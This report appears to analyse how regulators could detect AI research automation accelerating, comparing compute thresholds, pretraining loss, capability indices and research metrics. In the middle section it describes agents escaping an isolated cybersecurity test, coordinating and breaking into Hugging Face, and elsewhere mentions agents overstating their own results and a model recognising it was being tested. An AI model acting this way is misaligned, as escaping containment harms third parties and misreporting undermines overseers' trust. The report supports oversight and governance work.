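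In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome fits the other evidence that AI can carry out research more reliably than it can produce a worthwhile finding.

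In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, four records set between late 2025 and early 2026 credited an AI agent alongside a person, and METR (2026) judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that, on research tasks from Epoch AI's own work, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

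Anthropic's results look much better, but its researchers set the goals. In one of its standard tests, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

Anthropic also had a team of agents work on how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

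### Efficient research without original methods

Choosing experiments well and inventing methods are different skills. When a task has a clear score, a model can try variations of known techniques, abandon the bad ones early and build on the good ones. With only 40 hours of computing, human experts probably work much the same way, so *TasteVal* gives them little chance to benefit from originality. Trying variations was not enough in Epoch AI's test, where the agents could run many experiments but had no idea good enough to match the human method.

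In Tadepalli's terms, choosing experiments better makes AI more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, but doesn't increase the share of tasks it can do. If people still have to supply the new methods, the speed at which they do so will eventually limit progress, however efficiently AI tests their ideas.

How soon this limit matters depends on how much progress comes from original methods. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Patel and Han's finding that better data contributed more than better training methods supports this view. Gundlach and colleagues' work is evidence against it, because they attribute most past efficiency gains to the transformer. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal for several years and still depend on people for the next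 idea as important as the transformer.

The gap could also close quickly. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, and models may learn to invent methods just as they learned to choose experiments. But full automation would also require AI to judge its own results accurately, and the agents in Epoch AI's test overstated theirs. An automated laboratory that did the same could use its compute to build on methods that do not work.

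## Which measurements would show an explosion coming

OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures on research automation voluntarily. Current laws rely mainly on a simpler measurement, the number of calculations used to train a model. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers of these models have extra safety duties. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

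### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold can give early notice because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before starting it. A regulator could hear about a model months before anyone can test it. But outsiders can't easily check a developer's estimate of the run's size. By one estimate, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so counting a company's chips gives little idea of the size of its largest run.

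Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. As Chan, Winter and colleagues describe it, about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation, but they coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

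The disclosure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but "most" allows exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that agreements to monitor large computing clusters may already be too late, because smaller clusters could train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that the largest Claude models may well have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶.

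Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations. How long it would take for algorithmic progress to offset that cut depends on how fast efficiency improves. If it improves 2.5-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in two and a half years. At the upper estimate of 10-fold a year, the same reduction will happen in one year, or in six months if AI doubles that speed of progress.

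Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assume that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. Caputo cited growing evidence that pretraining might be stalling, but it instead improved faster in 2026 than before. However, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits recent gains mainly to better algorithms, which is a different reason to doubt the laws' compute thresholds. Kaplan thinks a developer with no limit on the speed of its research may be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ operations. If so, a software-driven explosion could happen entirely below the legal threshold.

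### Pretraining loss as a common limit

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, instead of measuring the computers. To measure this loss, a developer gives the model some text and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*.

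*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the later model.

OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. Another improvement of the same size would lower the loss to 0.703, just above that range.

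Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Loss has several advantages as an early warning. It summarises broad ability in one number, does not saturate as easily as a benchmark, and may reflect abilities that nobody has thought to test. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Because loss improves with better methods as well as with more compute, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than compute alone for pacing AI development.

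However, companies cannot directly compare their loss figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 900 on the same page of text. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test text.

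The unknown minimum loss, which Pachocki acknowledges, is a harder problem. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss approaches some minimum above zero. If the minimum on OpenAI's scale were 0.6, the improvement from 0.761 to 0.732 would have removed 18% of the remaining avoidable loss. If it were 0.3, the same improvement would have removed 6%. Without knowing the minimum, we cannot tell from the loss alone how much a given drop matters.

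### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On Anthropic's scale, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic's best internal model, from November, reached 0.225.

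Loss fell by about 0.0017 a month from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.0036 a month from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. The comparison exaggerates this apparent doubling because it starts from a public release and ends with a model still inside the company. Fable 5.2 accounts for only about half of the later fall, so an outsider who saw only released models would find a smaller acceleration.

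Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. One reason is that it does not register gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index:

| Model | Loss, on its developer's own scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
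| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's best internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Someone watching only loss would also have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

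Loss curves miss some gains in capability, and Ivanov estimates how much in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is not confident about, then a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

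Loss can also suggest more acceleration than other measures. METR estimated in November that OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Capability indices accelerated much less, and researchers disagree about why. Post-training may not yet have made full use of the better models, or the same drop in loss may now bring smaller gains. OpenAI also measures loss on its own code, so the improvement could be smaller on other text. Because the relationship between loss and capability is unstable, a fast drop in loss would not prove that an explosion has begun, but it would be a good reason to check whether one has.

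Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of training, or train the model on a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose nothing if the finished model worked just as well. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. They think competent auditors could catch obvious tricks by inspecting the training methods and data, though it may be unclear what counts as a trick.

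Companies are much less tempted to cheat on a measurement if nothing depends on it. OpenAI and Anthropic had little reason to make their models' losses look bad before anyone proposed a limit. A binding limit would also make loss less informative about research. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep discovering better methods without using them, so the published curve would be flat while unused progress built up. If a company then abandoned the limit, it could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, preferably with a limit on algorithmic progress too.

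Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Four related models, from smallest to largest, scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 in Anthropic's automated alignment audits, where lower scores are better. This is weak evidence that stronger pretraining improves alignment, because Kaplan acknowledges that the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

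Kaplan proposes combining several measurements rather than relying on a single limit. Companies would keep loss as an early warning and add a capabilities index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI speeds up research and how far people remain involved. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. A 30-day wait, for example, would make a three-month round of improvement a third longer and a one-month round twice as long, so it would slow progress most when progress was fastest.

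### Capability indices

An index such as AECI measures the finished model, including what it gained from reinforcement learning. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, to combine many benchmarks into one score. In a simple version, the expected score of a model with ability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

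Here *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. An analyst chooses the values that best fit the known scores. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, so the same scale can include old models and new benchmarks.

The formula also shows why saturated tests make gains in ability hard to detect. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty scores 88%. At 4 units it scores 98.2%, and at 5 units 99.3%. The step from 4 to 5 is a large gain in ability but adds only about one correct answer in a hundred, which is easy to mistake for noise. The index then depends heavily on a few harder tests. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about as wide as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best internal model on AECI.

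Epoch AI looks for acceleration in such noisy data by fitting several curves, including a straight line and one that bends sharply upwards, and checking which best predicts data left out of the fit. This method can establish that progress has sped up only after enough new models have appeared. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that progress had accelerated, about two years after its index began to rise faster.

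Public scores lag even further behind, because companies keep their newest models to themselves. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. The company's public models had gained 4.7 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August. At that pace, the internal model was about three months ahead. During an explosion, a three-month delay could hide years' worth of progress.

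A company has less reason to make its index score look bad than to make its loss look bad. To lower its score, as Kaplan notes, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its best one. Inflated scores are more likely, since companies want their models to look capable and may tune them to popular tests. An index also doesn't show why the models improved.

### Research spending and researchers' time

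To find out whether AI is speeding up research, we need data on the research itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They argue that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and do not measure how much faster a real company works.

One proposed metric is the *capital share* of research spending, the fraction that goes to computers rather than staff. We would expect this share to rise if AI takes over research, but it also rises when a company runs more experiments. Suppose that out of every $100, a company spends $20 on staff, $70 on experiments and training, and $10 on running AI researchers. Its capital share is 80%. The share rises to 88% whether the company doubles its spending on experiments and training to $140 or increases its spending on AI researchers from $10 to $80.

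The capital share is therefore useful mainly if a company breaks it down into its parts. Chan, Winter and colleagues ask for this three-way breakdown, which would also help in estimating the returns to research effort. Even then, the figures measure how much AI labour a company buys, not what that labour achieves.

How researchers spend their time shows more directly where people are still needed. If AI takes over coding, researchers may spend more hours choosing ideas or checking results. If they then start spending less time on those too, the remaining obstacles to full automation are probably shrinking. However, people could spend less time checking AI's work either because it has become reliable or because they no longer have time to check it properly.

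Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If a company gave AI a larger role in high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI's work, that would be much more worrying than either change alone. They also want companies to track capabilities and safety research separately, since AI may speed up one more than the other.

### A catalogue of research tasks

The task categories in general use are too broad for useful time records. O\*NET, a standard database of about 1,000 American jobs, lists developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software" as one task of computer research scientists, a description that covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

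Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed catalogue, with over 60 tasks in six categories. The category for running models, for example, includes monitoring training and keeping large chip clusters working and public services stable. Epoch AI split tasks further when AI might automate their parts at very different times, and took particular care with tasks that require research taste.

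Each task has a rating from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (full autonomy). Anthropic used this scale to estimate that Claude leads about 26% of the company's research. Researchers can also use a catalogue of tasks to interpret other measurements. If a model improves on a benchmark, they can check which tasks the benchmark covers and which it leaves out.

An average rating could hide the most important differences between companies. Suppose one company rates half of its tasks 3 and half 4, while another rates half 5 and half 2, so both average 3.5. At the first company, people still direct or supervise every task. At the second, half of the tasks can run at machine speed, but people still do most of the work in the other half, which limits the speed of the whole process. Companies should therefore publish the rating of each task, especially the lowest ratings.

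The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and nobody knows which tasks AI must automate to start an explosion. Some tasks may become unnecessary, as AI researchers might not need to write memos to one another, for instance. AI could also do research in ways that are nothing like current human work, and a list of human tasks would then omit most of what mattered.

### Two laboratories with the same gain

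Suppose two companies each train their best model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Company A then keeps the same methods and buys enough chips to train with ten times as much compute. Company B keeps the same chips and makes its pretraining methods ten times as efficient. Effective compute rises tenfold at both companies.

| Measurement | Company A: ten times the training compute | Company B: ten times the efficiency |
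|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Rises to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Stays at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Legal threshold of 10²⁶ | Crosses it | Stays below it |
| Pretraining loss | Falls | Falls by about the same amount |
| Capabilities index | Rises by about 15 points | Rises by about 15 points |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Unchanged | Rises tenfold |
| Capital share of research spending | Rises from 80% to about 88% | Stays at 80% |

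One estimate suggests that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and the index figure assumes the same for every doubling of effective compute. The last row uses the earlier budget and assumes that a tenth of the $70 for experiments and training goes to final training runs.

Of the two companies, only B could be at the start of a software-driven explosion, but its chip count and capital share don't change. Its capital share would stay at 80% even if B moved a large part of its computing from experiments to AI researchers. Loss and the capabilities index improve at both companies, so telling the two apart requires measuring efficiency separately.

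If B had improved reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, its capabilities index could have risen just as much while its loss stayed the same, so a regulator who relied on loss and compute would not notice the improvement.

A tenfold gain in efficiency is evidence of acceleration only if we know how long it took. At the normal rate of 2.5-fold a year, B would need two and a half years. If B did it in six months, its efficiency would be improving five times as fast as normal. We would then need to know who did the research. Progress might soon return to its old speed if B's staff had one very good idea, but the next gain could come even sooner if AI had taken over more of the tasks and B's researchers now spent their time supervising it.

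Anyone outside the company who obtained the methods B discovered could match the old frontier model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the lower threshold that Anthropic has proposed.

### What outsiders can count

Outsiders can estimate A's progress from chip sales, data centre construction and electricity use, often well before a model exists. They have no comparable way to follow B's. The measurements closest to the cause of an explosion are also the ones that a company can most easily keep secret:

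| Measurement | What it misses | When a change would appear | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Better methods and most experiments | Before training | Keep each run just below a threshold |
| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning and better tools | After pretraining | Train in a way that raises loss but not the cost of using the model |
| Capabilities index | The cause of progress, and work that is hard to grade | After post-training | Tune to the tests, or withhold the best model |
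| Research spending, in three parts | Whether AI labour is productive | As the company shifts its budget | Relabel one kind of computing as another |
| Researchers' time | Research that no longer involves people | As people change how they work | Use vague categories |
| Ratings of research tasks | New kinds of research, and gains in speed | As AI takes over each task | Grade its own AI too harshly or generously |

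Research metrics can show an explosion coming earlier than a capabilities index can, because AI has to start doing the research before its discoveries can improve a finished model. They can also give false alarms. A company might hand half of its research to AI and make progress no faster, as the gap between token use and experiments at OpenAI suggests. Loss and capability scores are needed to check whether the extra activity produces better models.

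Regulators could start with measures that are easy to collect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider staff numbers, the distribution of compute and the capital share relatively straightforward for companies to track, and suggest that outside researchers start by estimating the first two from public sources. If these estimates showed that a company's models kept improving while its staff and compute barely grew, regulators would have a good reason to ask for its internal records.

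### Reporting, audits and their costs

Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside it. They found that early transparency laws did not focus on research automation. In their September paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report.

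They propose that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to public authorities and independent auditors. The reports could include data on bottlenecks and the speed of progress, and explain how a company decides to give its AI systems a larger role in research, where it uses them in high-stakes decisions, how it oversees them and what incidents have occurred. Governments would also fund outside organisations to take measurements, and could require independent evaluations. Anthropic already plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

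An audit seems to require a modest amount of work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took one person roughly half a year, plus the time of the employees METR interviewed. Regular audits of every leading company would take more work, and some proposed metrics need much more effort than others. Counting researchers is easy, but a randomised trial that compares people with and without AI takes time away from research. Detailed time records also intrude on employees' privacy.

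Companies may worry more about what competitors could learn. Pachocki says OpenAI hesitated to publish its losses for this reason, and McCandlish accepts that disclosing training compute has a downside for Anthropic. Information about successful methods could also speed up other developers, which would defeat the purpose of the reports. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. But totals could hide an explosion at a single company. If one of five similar companies doubled its speed, the average would rise by only 20%.

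Auditors also need agreed definitions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that a company could relabel its work so that less of its computing counts as capabilities research. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities work. Counting everything would be simplest, but it would give companies no incentive to move computing towards safety.

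The timing of reports may matter as much as their contents. In the worked example from Chan, Winter and colleagues, progress that would take a year at today's pace eventually takes about five weeks. A quarterly report would then cover more than two and a half years' worth of progress, and the models it described could already be obsolete. If companies had to report each stronger internal model when they finished it, before it started doing research, auditors would have a chance to act on what they learned.
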